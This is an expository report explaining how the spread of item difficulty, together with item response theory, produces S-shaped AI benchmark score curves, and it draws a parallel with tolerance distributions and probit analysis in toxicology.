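# Item Difficulty Distributions and the S-Shaped Curves of AI Benchmark Scores

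## Benchmark scores, items and the S-shaped curve

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers and outside evaluators give to AI models to compare them. Some benchmarks are exams in science or law, and others consist of mathematics problems or faulty software that a model has to repair. Scores on many benchmarks stay near the bottom for a while, climb quickly through the middle and level off near the top, so a plot of them over time looks like a stretched letter S.

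One explanation for the S-shaped curve is that a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. If models solve the questions roughly in order of difficulty, and most questions are of medium difficulty, the score will rise fastest while models are learning to solve those. This is plausible, but other mechanisms could produce the same curve, and choosing among them requires being clear about what a score is and what the horizontal axis measures.

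### What goes into a score

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. GPQA Diamond, a widely used science benchmark, has 198 four-option multiple-choice items in biology, physics and chemistry. In one physics item, the test-taker is given the lifetimes of two quantum states and must choose which of four energy differences would let an observer tell the states apart. According to *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from the evaluator Vals AI, expert checkers answered every item correctly, while at most one in three non-experts answered any given item correctly.

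A grader marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the benchmark score is the average of those marks. With N items, and Yⱼ for the mark on item j,

score = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N.

One item in GPQA Diamond is therefore worth about half a percentage point, and a score of 95.45% is 189 right answers out of 198. With so few items, luck affects scores. A model with an even chance of answering each item correctly would usually score within about seven points of 50%, so differences of a point or two between models mean little.

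Averaging also discards information about which items a model solves and how consistently it solves them. Two models can both score 50% without solving any of the same items. A model that always solves the same half of the items also gets the same average score as one that solves each item in 50% of its attempts.

### GPQA Diamond from 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran GPQA Diamond on dozens of models. The table shows how the best or nearly the best scores rose over time. The rows up to July 2025 come from Epoch AI, and the two later rows come from Vals AI.

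| Model version | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 31% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 42% |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 54% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 84% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95% |

Scores took a year to rise from 31% to 54%, six months to rise another 23 points, and fourteen months to rise the next 18. The rise then nearly stopped. On September 1, 2026, the February model still led Vals AI's ranking, with GPT-5.6 Sol a quarter of a point behind. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The change of evaluator halfway down the table makes the scores slightly less comparable. The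 two evaluators differ by about a point on Grok 4 and by nearly four on o1.

The lower bend of the S is harder to see here because GPT-4 was already above the bottom at the start of the table. Among older and smaller models, Llama 2-70B scored 26% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 27 to 28%, barely above the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, shows a slow start more clearly. In Epoch AI's runs, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1%, the October 2024 version scored 2%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 25%.

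MMLU, an exam that ranges from history to law and computer science, went through the same cycle earlier. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, then scores reached 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so the practical maximum is near 93%.

Guessing raises the floor of a score curve, and faulty items lower its ceiling. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes a correction for both, which rescales scores so that guessing counts as 0% and the highest attainable score as 100%. Correcting for guessing alone reduces GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond from 31% to 8%. The ceiling can matter even more, as in the first version of FrontierMath, which had an error rate of 43% in its three lower tiers.

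### Time, compute and capability

The table has dates on its horizontal axis, the natural choice for predicting when a benchmark will saturate. But a model's release date is only a rough guide to its ability, because developers keep releasing small, cheap models alongside their best ones. Ministral 3B, released in October 2024, scored 25% on GPQA Diamond, while o1-mini, released a month earlier, scored 60%. Score curves over time therefore usually follow only the best models available at each date.

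A second axis is log compute, the logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Each tenfold increase covers the same distance on this axis, so going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations is the same step as going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. Owen (2024) is an early systematic study of scores against training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the observation that scores are roughly S-shaped in both compute and time, while *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites it for an approximately straight-line relation between performance and log compute. The two descriptions are compatible because the middle of an S is nearly straight, so someone with data from only that part could easily miss the bends. Owen also pointed out that forecasts are especially hard to make before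 a benchmark reaches the steep part of the curve.

The S can also appear within the training of a single model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve to the share of 1,000 held-out problems that a model solves during this training, against log compute. The fits exclude roughly the first 1,500 hours of processor time because including them makes the fits less stable, so there is less evidence for the lower bend than for the rest of the curve.

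The remaining axis is capability, a single number, written θ, for how able a model is. Researchers can't measure θ directly, so they estimate it from results, for instance by combining scores on several benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues used such a combined score, and also tried Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They fitted S-curves to the scores of 38 models on six benchmarks and tested the fits on models released later. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points with the combined score on the horizontal axis, 8.0 with Elo, 10.2 with log compute and 14.6 with release date. They assumed an S-curve every time, so the errors can be used to compare the axes but not to tell whether an S-curve fits better than some other curve would.

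Why should the axis matter to the shape? Take an invented benchmark on which models score 10% with 1 unit of training compute, 50% with 9 units and 90% with 81 units, following the formula

score = C / (C + 9),

where C is compute. Each of those steps multiplies compute by nine, so on a logarithmic axis the three points are evenly spaced and the curve is a symmetrical S. Now plot the same scores against C itself. The first 50 points of score take 9 units of compute and the next 40 take 72 more. The curve is steepest at the very start and flattens from there on, with no slow beginning at all. Nothing about the models or the questions has changed.

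Changing the horizontal axis of an S-shaped curve preserves the S if the new quantity rises linearly with the old one, because the change only stretches or shifts the curve. This is roughly true for the best models. Pimpale and colleagues found that a straight line against either release date or log compute accounted for more than 91% of the variation in either capability measure. This relationship is empirical, though, and can fail. If capability stood still for two years and then jumped, a score that followed a smooth S against capability would have a flat stretch when plotted against time.

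Vals AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, where it scored 67.4% with extended reasoning switched off and 75.3% with it switched on. Both results have the same release date and training compute, so a single curve of score against either variable cannot pass through both. They can have different positions on the capability axis because θ is estimated from the results themselves. How much the S-shape depends on the scale chosen for θ is a separate question.

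### The logistic function and the curve of a single item

The S-curve in most of this work is the logistic function,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At its midpoint σ(0) = 0.5. Two units to the left σ(−2) = 0.12, and two units to the right σ(2) = 0.88; by σ(4) = 0.98 the curve is almost flat. The slope is greatest at the midpoint, where it is 0.25, and has fallen to about 0.10 two units away on either side. The climb from 10% to 90% covers 4.4 units. The two halves match, in that σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so a logistic curve leaves the floor exactly as gradually as it approaches the ceiling. Real score curves need not.

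A logistic curve can describe a single item as well as a whole benchmark. Its use for single items comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human exams. IRT starts from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item, and estimates the test-takers' abilities and the items' difficulties together. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) set out the two standard versions in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, with language models as the test-takers.

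The one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model, gives each item a difficulty b. The probability that a model of capability θ solves the item is

P = σ(θ − b).

The probability that a model solves an item depends only on the gap between the model's capability, θ, and the item's difficulty. An item's difficulty is the capability at which a model has an even chance of solving it, guessing aside. The item response curve plots the probability of success against θ. Under the one-parameter model, every item has the same curve, shifted left for an easy item and right for a hard one.

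The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how sharply success rises around the difficulty:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Suppose the quantum-states question has difficulty b = 1 (the number is invented). The table gives the probability of a right answer for five models of increasing capability, under three values of a.

| Capability θ | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
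| 0 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The column for a = 1 is the one-parameter model, in which a model has to gain four units of capability to go from a 12% chance of success to an 88% chance. Doubling the discrimination halves that distance to two units, and with a very large a the chance jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 at θ = 1. Discrimination also affects which of two equally difficult items a model does better on. A model at θ = 0 does better on an item with a = 0.5 than on one with a = 2, while a model at θ = 2 does better on the item with a = 2.

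The lowest of these probabilities are too low for a four-option question, because a model can guess the answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the usual correction, which adds a third parameter of about 0.25 for guessing. The probability becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(a(θ − b)), and the 12% in the table becomes 34%.

The chapter also explains what the probability of a right answer on a single item means. A person who has already seen a question can't come to it fresh again, so in human testing statisticians have to infer this probability. A language model that keeps no memory between attempts, and whose answers vary at random, can be asked the same question a thousand times. The share of right answers then estimates the probability directly, so the item's curve can be examined in a way that a school exam item's cannot.

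### Two benchmarks with one score curve

Two very different benchmarks of 100 items can have nearly the same score curve. In the first, every item has difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, so the probability of solving each item rises gradually, and at the same rate for all of them. The expected score is therefore the a = 1 column of the table: 12% at θ = −1, 50% at θ = 1 and 88% at θ = 3. In the second, a model always fails an item if its capability is below the item's difficulty and always solves it if its capability is above. Suppose 12 items have difficulties below −1, 38 between −1 and 1, 38 between 1 and 3, and 12 above 3. The scores at the same three capabilities are again 12%, 50% and 88%, and placing the difficulties more finely within these ranges can match the rest of the curve as closely as 100 items allow.

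The S shape comes from the gradual rise of each item in the first benchmark and from the spread of difficulty among the items in the second. Real benchmarks presumably have some of both. Ho and colleagues attribute the steepness of a benchmark's curve to how widely its tasks spread in difficulty, which emphasizes the second mechanism. Average scores cannot show how much each mechanism contributes, since the two invented benchmarks have the same averages. Repeated attempts at single items can, because a model at θ = 1 would solve every item about half the time on the first benchmark, but on the second would always solve 50 items and never solve the other 50. The shape may also owe a good deal to something else, such as capability that speeds up and then slows down over time.

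## How items of different difficulty add up to an S-shaped curve

The easiest benchmark to analyze is one where each item flips from failed to solved at its own difficulty, like the second invented benchmark described earlier. Psychometricians call this perfect discrimination. JMP's *Item response curves*, a documentation page for a statistics program, shows the curve of such an item as a vertical step from 0% to 100%.

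### When every item flips

If all the items flip, finding a model's score is a matter of counting. The model solves every item that is easier than its own capability and no others, so

score at θ = (number of items with b < θ) / N.

The right-hand side also defines the cumulative distribution of item difficulty, which gives the share of items below each point on the scale. The score curve is therefore identical to this distribution. Toxicologists had already reached the same result for doses of poison.

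The table shows how a model does on ten items, with difficulties from −2.1 to 2.2, as its capability rises one unit at a time. The last column, explained in the next subsection, is for items whose chance of a correct answer rises gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

| Capability θ | Difficulties passed since the row above | Score if items flip | Score if items rise gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
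| −3 | none | 0% | 0% |
| −2 | −2.1 | 10% | 6% |
| −1 | −1.2 | 20% | 21% |
| 0 | −0.7, −0.4, −0.1 | 50% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 80% | 78% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 90% | 93% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 100% | 99% |

As its capability rises from −1 to 0, the model passes three difficulties and gains 30 points, but from 1 to 2 it passes only one and gains 10. With many items, the jumps become too small to see, and the slope of the score curve at any capability equals the density of items there, meaning the share of items per unit of capability. If F is the cumulative difficulty distribution and f is its density, the score at capability θ is F(θ) and the slope is f(θ), so the score rises fastest where the items are most crowded.

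Equal gains in capability can therefore be worth very different numbers of points. Two models one unit apart in capability differ by 30 points in the middle of this benchmark and by 10 near either end. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on this observation. It treats a benchmark as a set of equal weights placed along a difficulty axis, and the score as a model's success rate averaged over those weights. Moving the weights can change the gap between two models' scores, and even their order, even if the models stay the same.

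The curve does not depend on which models are tested. Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* stresses that a test's curve is the same however the test-takers' abilities are distributed. Testing fifty more weak models adds fifty points to the left end of a plot but leaves the underlying curve unchanged.

### When items rise gradually

If items rise gradually instead of flipping, the expected score at θ is the average of all the item response curves at that point:

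score at θ = (P₁(θ) + P₂(θ) + … + P_N(θ)) / N.

Truong and colleagues use this average as their formula for benchmark performance. Baker's textbook gives the example of a test with four items that differ in difficulty and discrimination. At θ = 1 the chances of success are 0.73, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.62, so the expected score is 2.61 out of 4, or 65%. In general, the curve has no simpler formula than the sum of the item probabilities.

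For some convenient shapes it does. Suppose every item's curve is a normal ogive, the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, and all the items have the same width w, which is the standard deviation of that distribution. A smaller w means a sharper rise. (A logistic item with discrimination a has nearly the same curve as a normal ogive of width 1.7/a.) Suppose also that the difficulties are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the difficulty spread.

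We can find the average without doing the integral by treating a gradual item as a flipping item with a threshold that varies between attempts. On each attempt, the threshold shifts from b by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation w, and the model succeeds if its capability is above the shifted threshold. The chance of success is then exactly the normal ogive. The varying threshold is only a calculating device, not a description of what happens inside a language model.

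Now pick an item at random and let a model attempt it. Two things determine the threshold: which item came up, and how far the threshold moved on that attempt. The two are independent, and variances of independent quantities add, so the threshold has variance s² + w². The sum of two independent normal quantities is also normal. The score curve is therefore another normal ogive, with

total width = √(s² + w²).

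This operation is a convolution. The score curve is the cumulative difficulty distribution blurred by the width of a single item's curve. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) contains the same identity in a different setting, in which averaging a normal ogive over a normal distribution gives a flatter normal ogive, and a larger variance flattens it more.

With an item width of 0.5 and a difficulty spread of 1.2, the total width is √(1.44 + 0.25) = 1.3. A normal ogive rises from 10% to 90% over 2.56 times its width, which is about 3.3 units of capability for the benchmark and about 1.3 for a single item. The ten items in the table have a difficulty spread of about 1.2, and the last column uses a width of 0.5 for each. For capabilities from −2 to 2, the formula predicts scores of 6%, 22%, 50%, 78% and 94%. These are within about a percentage point of the last column, even though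 ten items don't form a smooth distribution.

Because the widths combine as squares, the larger one mostly determines the total. If every item in this example flipped abruptly, the benchmark's climb would shorten only from 3.3 units to 3.1, whereas giving every item the same difficulty would shorten it to 1.3. The two widths are also interchangeable in the formula, so a benchmark with item width 1.2 and difficulty spread 0.5 has exactly the same curve. Ho and colleagues read steepness as a sign of the spread in difficulty, which is nearly right for the first benchmark but badly wrong for the second.

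Real items also differ in width. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore estimates two numbers for each item, the position on a model-capability axis where answers turn from wrong to right and the width of that transition. When widths differ, the variances still add, with w² replaced by the average of the items' squared widths. They also add when the items' curves aren't normal, as long as each curve is symmetric about the item's difficulty and has a finite variance. The normal assumption is needed only to conclude that the result is another normal ogive.

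### Ramps, staircases and S-curves

A score that starts at 0% and ends at 100% has to be flat at both ends, but it can take any rising path in between. The curve is an S if its slope increases to a single maximum and then decreases. If each item flips from wrong to right when ability reaches the item's difficulty, the slope is the density of difficulties, so the curve is an S only if that density has a single peak inside its range.

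The curve has a different shape when difficulties are distributed differently. If they are uniform, or evenly spread between two limits, the score rises in a straight line with a corner at each end. If they form two separate clusters, the score rises through the easy cluster, stays level across the gap, and rises again through the hard cluster. If most of the items are at the easy end, the curve is steep almost from the start.

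Blurring smooths these shapes but doesn't always remove them. The next table compares three invented benchmarks, all with an item width of 0.5 and a difficulty spread of about 1.2. Difficulties are normally distributed in the first benchmark, uniform between −2.1 and 2.1 in the second, and split in the third between two equal clusters around −1.15 and 1.15, each with a spread of 0.3. Each benchmark has a score of 50% at θ = 0, and the table gives the points gained in each half-unit step above that. The gains below θ = 0 mirror these.

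| Step in capability | Single bulge | Uniform | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 15.0 | 11.9 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 12.9 | 11.8 | 13.4 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 9.7 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 10.1 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

All three curves have nearly the same variance, but only the single-bulge curve is steepest at the center and flattens steadily away from it. The uniform benchmark's score rises at an almost constant rate until ability approaches the difficulty of the hardest items. The clustered benchmark's score rises slowly in the middle and fastest near θ = 1.15, where the harder cluster is.

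Baker's exercises include a similar contrast with ten Rasch items. When the difficulties are evenly spaced from −3 to 1.5, the curve is nearly straight from −3 to 1. When they all lie between −0.8 and 0.8, the curve has a well-defined S-shape much like that of a single item. Baker also mentions curves that rise, level off briefly and rise again.

Enough blurring turns a staircase-shaped score curve into an S-shaped one. Two equal normal clusters merge into one peak when the distance between their centers is at most twice the width of each after blurring. In the table, the centers are 2.3 apart and each blurred cluster has a width of 0.58, so the step remains. It would disappear with an item width above about 1.1. Blurring can merge peaks, but blurring a single-peaked distribution by a normal ogive or a logistic never creates a second one. The difficulties behind an S-shaped score curve could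 therefore have one peak, or several that the gradual rise of the items has smoothed over.

Any curve that rises from 0% to 100% is the cumulative curve of some distribution, so some set of flipping items would produce it. This means we can't test the account from the score curve alone. We also need to estimate the difficulty of each item and check whether those difficulties produce the observed curve.

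Benchmark averages are also too noisy to distinguish an S-curve from a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues chose the S-curve as a smoothed version of that line, and they fitted both to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The line accounted for 86.8% of the variation and the S-curve for 86.4%. Both fits had typical errors of about ten percentage points, while the single-bulge and uniform curves in the table above never differ by much more than four. With data this scattered, we would expect the two fits to be nearly tied even if every benchmark's difficulty distribution had a single bulge.

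### Why difficulties might bunch in the middle

The single peak in item difficulties has to come from how people write and choose items, because the mathematics doesn't require one. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reports that designers usually make a deliberate selection of items that cover a range of difficulty, are clearly answerable and have answers a grader can verify. This selection seems likely to trim both ends of the range, because questions that every current model already solves are of little use in a new benchmark, and the hardest questions often have answers nobody can check.

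But if the candidate questions are evenly spread in difficulty, filtering produces a bulge only if it is gradual, so that a question is less likely to be kept the further it is from the middle. Simply cutting off both ends leaves a shorter even spread, and the score is still a ramp. Gradual filtering is plausible when many writers and reviewers each apply their own idea of a suitable question, though this is conjecture.

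Another conjecture is based on the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many small independent influences is approximately normal. A question may be hard because it needs several steps, an obscure fact, a long calculation and a careful reading. If difficulty is the sum of many such parts, and no single part dominates, the difficulties of the questions will roughly follow a bell curve. But one part could easily dominate. The difficulty of olympiad problems, for instance, may depend mostly on whether the solver finds one key idea.

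Other shapes are also plausible. If a designer covers the whole range of difficulty evenly, the score curve will be a ramp. A benchmark with explicit tiers, such as FrontierMath, could have one cluster of items per tier. *The Benchmark Ceiling* describes a typical pattern in which capable models solve most items quickly and a small group of hard items remains unsolved for a long time. In that case, the difficulty distribution has a single peak with a long tail on the hard side, so the curve would be a lopsided S.

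Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks with the one-parameter model. For most benchmarks, they used 12 language models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and up to 32 attempts per item. For benchmarks that involve many-step tasks, they used published results from 15 to 66 models. They then rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and measured how far, on average, the items would have to move to be evenly spread.

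The distance was at least 0.10 on 10 of the 25 benchmarks. It was largest for ScienceQA, a set of science questions, at 0.178, and smallest for CORE-Bench Hard, in which models reproduce the results of published research, at 0.036. For GPQA Diamond it was 0.080. A sample of 198 difficulties from a normal distribution, rescaled so that the easiest is at 0 and the hardest at 1, would typically have a distance of about 0.11. By this measure, GPQA Diamond is neither clearly uniform nor clearly normal, and CORE-Bench Hard is close to uniform. A large distance does not necessarily mean that items are concentrated in the middle, since a concentration at one or both ends would also produce a large distance.

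Errors in the estimated item difficulties also add variance to the spread, as the unsteady threshold above does. This can make two real clusters look like one broad bulge, particularly when few models took the test.

Small benchmarks also have gaps. On AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, the five widest gaps between neighboring difficulties cover half of the range. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only on difficulties inside a gap, no number of repeated attempts is guaranteed to reveal the improvement. This worst case does not arise in the one-parameter statistical model they used to estimate the difficulties. There, greater capability raises the chance of success on every item, so the score still rises across a gap, but more slowly.

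### Averages of logistic curves

Logistic curves can rarely describe both single items and the whole benchmark exactly. Averaging a normal ogive over normally distributed difficulties gives another normal ogive, but the logistic curve lacks this property. Its average over a normal distribution has no elementary formula, as Li (2026) notes in *Certified minimax normal-scale mixtures for the logistic-normal integral*.

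The departure from a logistic is small. Take Rasch items with a difficulty spread of 1 and a model one unit above the average difficulty. On a single item of average difficulty, it would succeed 73.1% of the time. Its expected score on the whole benchmark is 69.7%, according to a numerical integration by Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026), in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution*. A standard approximation, which *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) derives, replaces the average with a flatter logistic,

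score ≈ σ((θ − m) / √(1 + πs²/8)),

where m is the average difficulty. For this model it gives 70.0%. At other capabilities the approximation stays within about half a percentage point of the true average.

As the difficulty spread grows, the average comes to resemble a normal ogive, and its gap from a logistic curve widens a little. The gap remains small because the two curves are so alike. *Low Complexity Approximate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Sparse Online Learning* (2021) reports that they differ by less than two percentage points everywhere when they have the same slope at the center. A slightly different scale brings the difference below one point.

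Near the ceiling, however, half a point can be a large share of the remaining errors. Five units above the average difficulty, the model in the example would fail about 1.1% of the items, while the flatter logistic predicts 1.4%, or about a third more failures. Someone who uses a fitted logistic to forecast when a benchmark will go from 98% to 99% is relying on the part of the curve where the approximation is worst relative to the number of remaining errors.

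The exact curve can still be computed without a formula. A logistic curve is a weighted average of normal ogives of different widths, and the sum-of-variances rule applies to each ogive separately. Li shows that eleven normal ogives are enough to keep the error below about one part in 10¹⁰.

If item difficulties follow a bridge distribution, the average of the items' logistic curves is exactly logistic. According to *A generalized linear mixed model for longitudinal binary data* (2011), this distribution is symmetric, with tails heavier than those of a normal distribution and lighter than those of a logistic one. Averaging Rasch items over it multiplies their slope by a number φ between 0 and 1. *Bayesian modelling of statistical region- and family-level clustered ordinal outcome data* (2021) gives the bridge distribution's variance as (π²/3)(1/φ² − 1). Adding the variance of a Rasch item's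 curve, π²/3, gives π²/(3φ²), the variance of the flatter logistic curve. For a benchmark's curve to be half as steep as its items' curves, the difficulties need a standard deviation of about 3.1 units, compared with 1.8 for a single item's curve. If the difficulties are normally distributed, the approximation above puts the required standard deviation at about 2.8.

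## Tolerance distributions in dose-response analysis

Toxicologists found an S-shaped curve when they plotted the share of animals killed by a poison against the dose. A small dose kills few animals, a large dose kills nearly all of them, and the share rises fastest in between. By the 1930s, toxicologists had explained the curve as the cumulative distribution of the animals' individual tolerances for the poison, although they were still debating in 2024 whether this explanation was correct. This report has applied the same explanation to benchmark items.

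### From the minimal to the median lethal dose

In 1927 the pharmacologist J. W. Trevan proposed measuring a poison's strength by its median lethal dose, the dose that kills half the population, now written LD50. Toxicologists had previously used the minimal lethal dose. Trevan objected that this term implies there is a dose just large enough to kill all or most animals of a species, while slightly smaller doses kill none. Anyone who had measured toxicity knew that no such dose exists. Redefining the term as the dose that kills the most sensitive animal doesn't help much, because a larger sample may always contain a more sensitive one.

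He also showed how unreliable small experiments are. Suppose one dose kills 25% of a population, another kills 75%, and an experimenter gives each to five animals. The larger dose will kill more animals in only 92% of such experiments. The two doses will tie in nearly 6%, and the smaller one will look deadlier in 2%.

The standard account of what lies behind the curve is by the statistician D. J. Finney, who worked with insecticide researchers at Rothamsted in England. Finney (1952), in *Probit Analysis*, defines an animal's tolerance as the dose below which it does not respond and above which it does. If f is the density of tolerances in the population, a dose λ₀ kills every animal whose tolerance is lower, so the share killed is

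P = ∫ f(λ) dλ, taken from 0 to λ₀.

This is the rule for a benchmark whose items flip, with animals in place of items.

J. H. Gaddum and C. I. Bliss turned the idea into a routine method. In 1933 Gaddum proposed converting each percentage killed into the matching number of standard deviations from the center of a normal distribution, and found that the results formed a straight line against log dose. A year later Bliss added 5 to Gaddum's number, so that people calculating by hand could avoid negative values, and named the result a probit. Both men had rediscovered a method from psychology. Finney credits it to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 applied the same conversion to the share of trials in which a person correctly judged which of two weights was heavier.

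### Probit analysis of five doses

In Finney's first worked example, separate batches of about fifty chrysanthemum aphids were sprayed with different concentrations of rotenone, a plant-derived insecticide. Insects too badly affected to walk more than a few steps were counted as killed. Another 49 aphids got the spray without rotenone, and all survived.

| Concentration (mg/l) | Log₁₀ concentration | Killed | Share killed | Probit | Killed according to the fitted line |
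|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.41 | 6 of 50 | 12% | 3.82 | 6.8 |
| 3.8 | 0.58 | 16 of 48 | 33% | 4.56 | 16.2 |
| 5.1 | 0.71 | 24 of 46 | 52% | 5.05 | 24.8 |
| 7.7 | 0.89 | 42 of 49 | 86% | 6.08 | 39.1 |
| 10.2 | 1.01 | 44 of 50 | 88% | 6.18 | 45.2 |

The analysis starts by taking the logarithm of each concentration, here called x, and converting each percentage into a probit. A kill of 50% has a probit of 5. A kill of 84% is one standard deviation above the center of a normal distribution, so its probit is 6. If log tolerances are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected probit at x is

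Y = 5 + (x − μ)/σ.

The S-curve is now a straight line with slope 1/σ. Finney drew the line by eye and got Y = 2.25 + 4.01x. It reaches a probit of 5 at x = 0.687, so the median lethal concentration is 10^0.687, or 4.86 mg/l. The slope gives a σ of about 0.25, which makes one standard deviation a factor of 1.8 in concentration. Roughly two thirds of the aphids therefore have tolerances between 2.7 and 8.7 mg/l. A steeper line would mean that their tolerances were more alike.

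The last step is to convert the line back into expected deaths and compare them with the observed counts. The largest gap is about three aphids, well within what chance would produce. But the data cover only kill rates between 12% and 88%, which is enough to estimate the median and spread of tolerances but gives little information about the shape of the distribution's tails.

### Why toxicologists take the logarithm of dose

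Tolerances measured in plain concentration usually have a distribution with a long right tail, because a few insects can withstand extremely high doses. Taking logarithms shortens the tail and often makes the distribution close to normal.

There may be a biological reason why logarithms work. If many factors each affect an animal's threshold modestly, and their effects multiply, the central limit theorem makes the logarithm of the threshold roughly normal. Hattis (1999) gives this argument for lognormal tolerances and notes that traditional probit analysis rests on the same assumption. Finney thought the logarithm needed no justification beyond simplifying the analysis, and that a fractional power of the concentration might work better for some fungicides.

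As with training compute, the curve's shape depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. On a log scale, the fitted rotenone curve is symmetrical and steepest at 4.86 mg/l, where half the aphids die. On a linear scale, it is steepest near 3.5 mg/l, where about 28% die, and it levels off much more gradually than it starts to rise.

### Animals as items and doses as models

In the comparison with AI benchmarks, the model corresponds to the dose and the test items correspond to the insects. A stronger model solves more items, just as a stronger dose kills more insects.

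| Dose-response analysis | AI benchmark |
|---|---|
| Dose, usually logged | Capability, or log compute |
| Animal | Item |
| Tolerance | Item difficulty |
| Death | Right answer |
| Share of animals killed | Benchmark score |
| Median lethal dose | Capability at which the score is 50% |
| Spread of log tolerances | Difficulty spread |

In the 1940s the psychologist G. A. Ferguson used Fechner's method to choose items for mental tests, apparently unaware that biologists had adopted and refined it. Finney then reanalyzed Ferguson's data with probits to connect the two traditions.

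The comparison is inexact. A toxicologist knows the dose in milligrams per liter before the experiment begins, whereas researchers have to estimate a model's capability from its results. At least the developer knows log compute in advance, but it describes a model's training less completely than a dose describes a treatment. Two models trained with the same compute may differ in their data and methods, while two batches sprayed with the same concentration of rotenone have had the same treatment.

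Each dose in the rotenone table went to different aphids, so nobody knows whether an aphid that survived 3.8 mg/l would have died at 5.1. On a benchmark, every model attempts the same items, so researchers can follow an item from the weakest model to the strongest and see roughly where it goes from failed to solved. Toxicologists can rarely measure a tolerance so directly. One exception was a test of the heart drug digitalis, in which they slowly infused the drug into anesthetized cats and recorded the dose at which each cat died.

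The most important difference is that a model can attempt the same item many times. An animal can die only once, so it was very hard for toxicologists to check whether tolerance, as they had defined it, exists.

### Berkson and the logistic curve

Toxicologists' data did not require them to use the normal curve. R. A. Fisher and Frank Yates suggested the logistic function as an alternative, and the statistician Joseph Berkson became its main advocate. In *Approximation of Chi-Square by Probits and by Logits*, Berkson (1946) pointed out that the curve of death rates against dose can be interpreted as either a cumulative normal distribution or a logistic function. He replaced the probit with the logit, ln(P/(1 − P)), which also turns the curve into a straight line. He favored the logistic partly because he had found a way of fitting it that simplified the calculations.

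Finney replied that the normal distribution of log tolerances might be inexact, but there was no reason to think the logistic was any closer to the truth. He added that only very large experiments could tell the two apart, and that both methods usually lead to the same conclusions in practice.

The rotenone data support him. A logistic curve fitted to the same five batches gives a median lethal concentration of 4.85 mg/l, compared with 4.86 for the probit line, and the expected deaths differ by less than one aphid in every batch. The curves diverge widely only far outside the data. The estimated concentration needed to kill 999 aphids in 1,000 is about 29 mg/l with the probit line and about 47 mg/l with the logistic curve.

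The argument was also about what the curve meant. *The Individual Tolerance Concept Is Not the Sole Explanation* (Newman and McCloskey, 2000) reports that early supporters of the logistic attacked the normal curve by attacking the idea of individual tolerance behind it. Defenders won the argument at the time by citing cases such as the digitalis test, in which the cats' lethal doses did follow a lognormal distribution. But this evidence doesn't settle the question, because each cat supplied only one lethal dose. A group of identical cats, each with a risk of dying that grew as the drug built up, would also have died at a range of doses.

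### Fixed tolerance or chance

Two different populations can produce the same dose-response curve. In one, each animal has a fixed tolerance, so a given dose always kills the same individuals. In the other, all the animals are alike, and the dose sets each one's chance of dying. Finney allowed for both kinds of variation, since he expected tolerance to differ between animals and also to vary within each animal from one occasion to the next. As with the blurring of item difficulties, the two sources of variation add together, and the slope of the probit line measures only their total.

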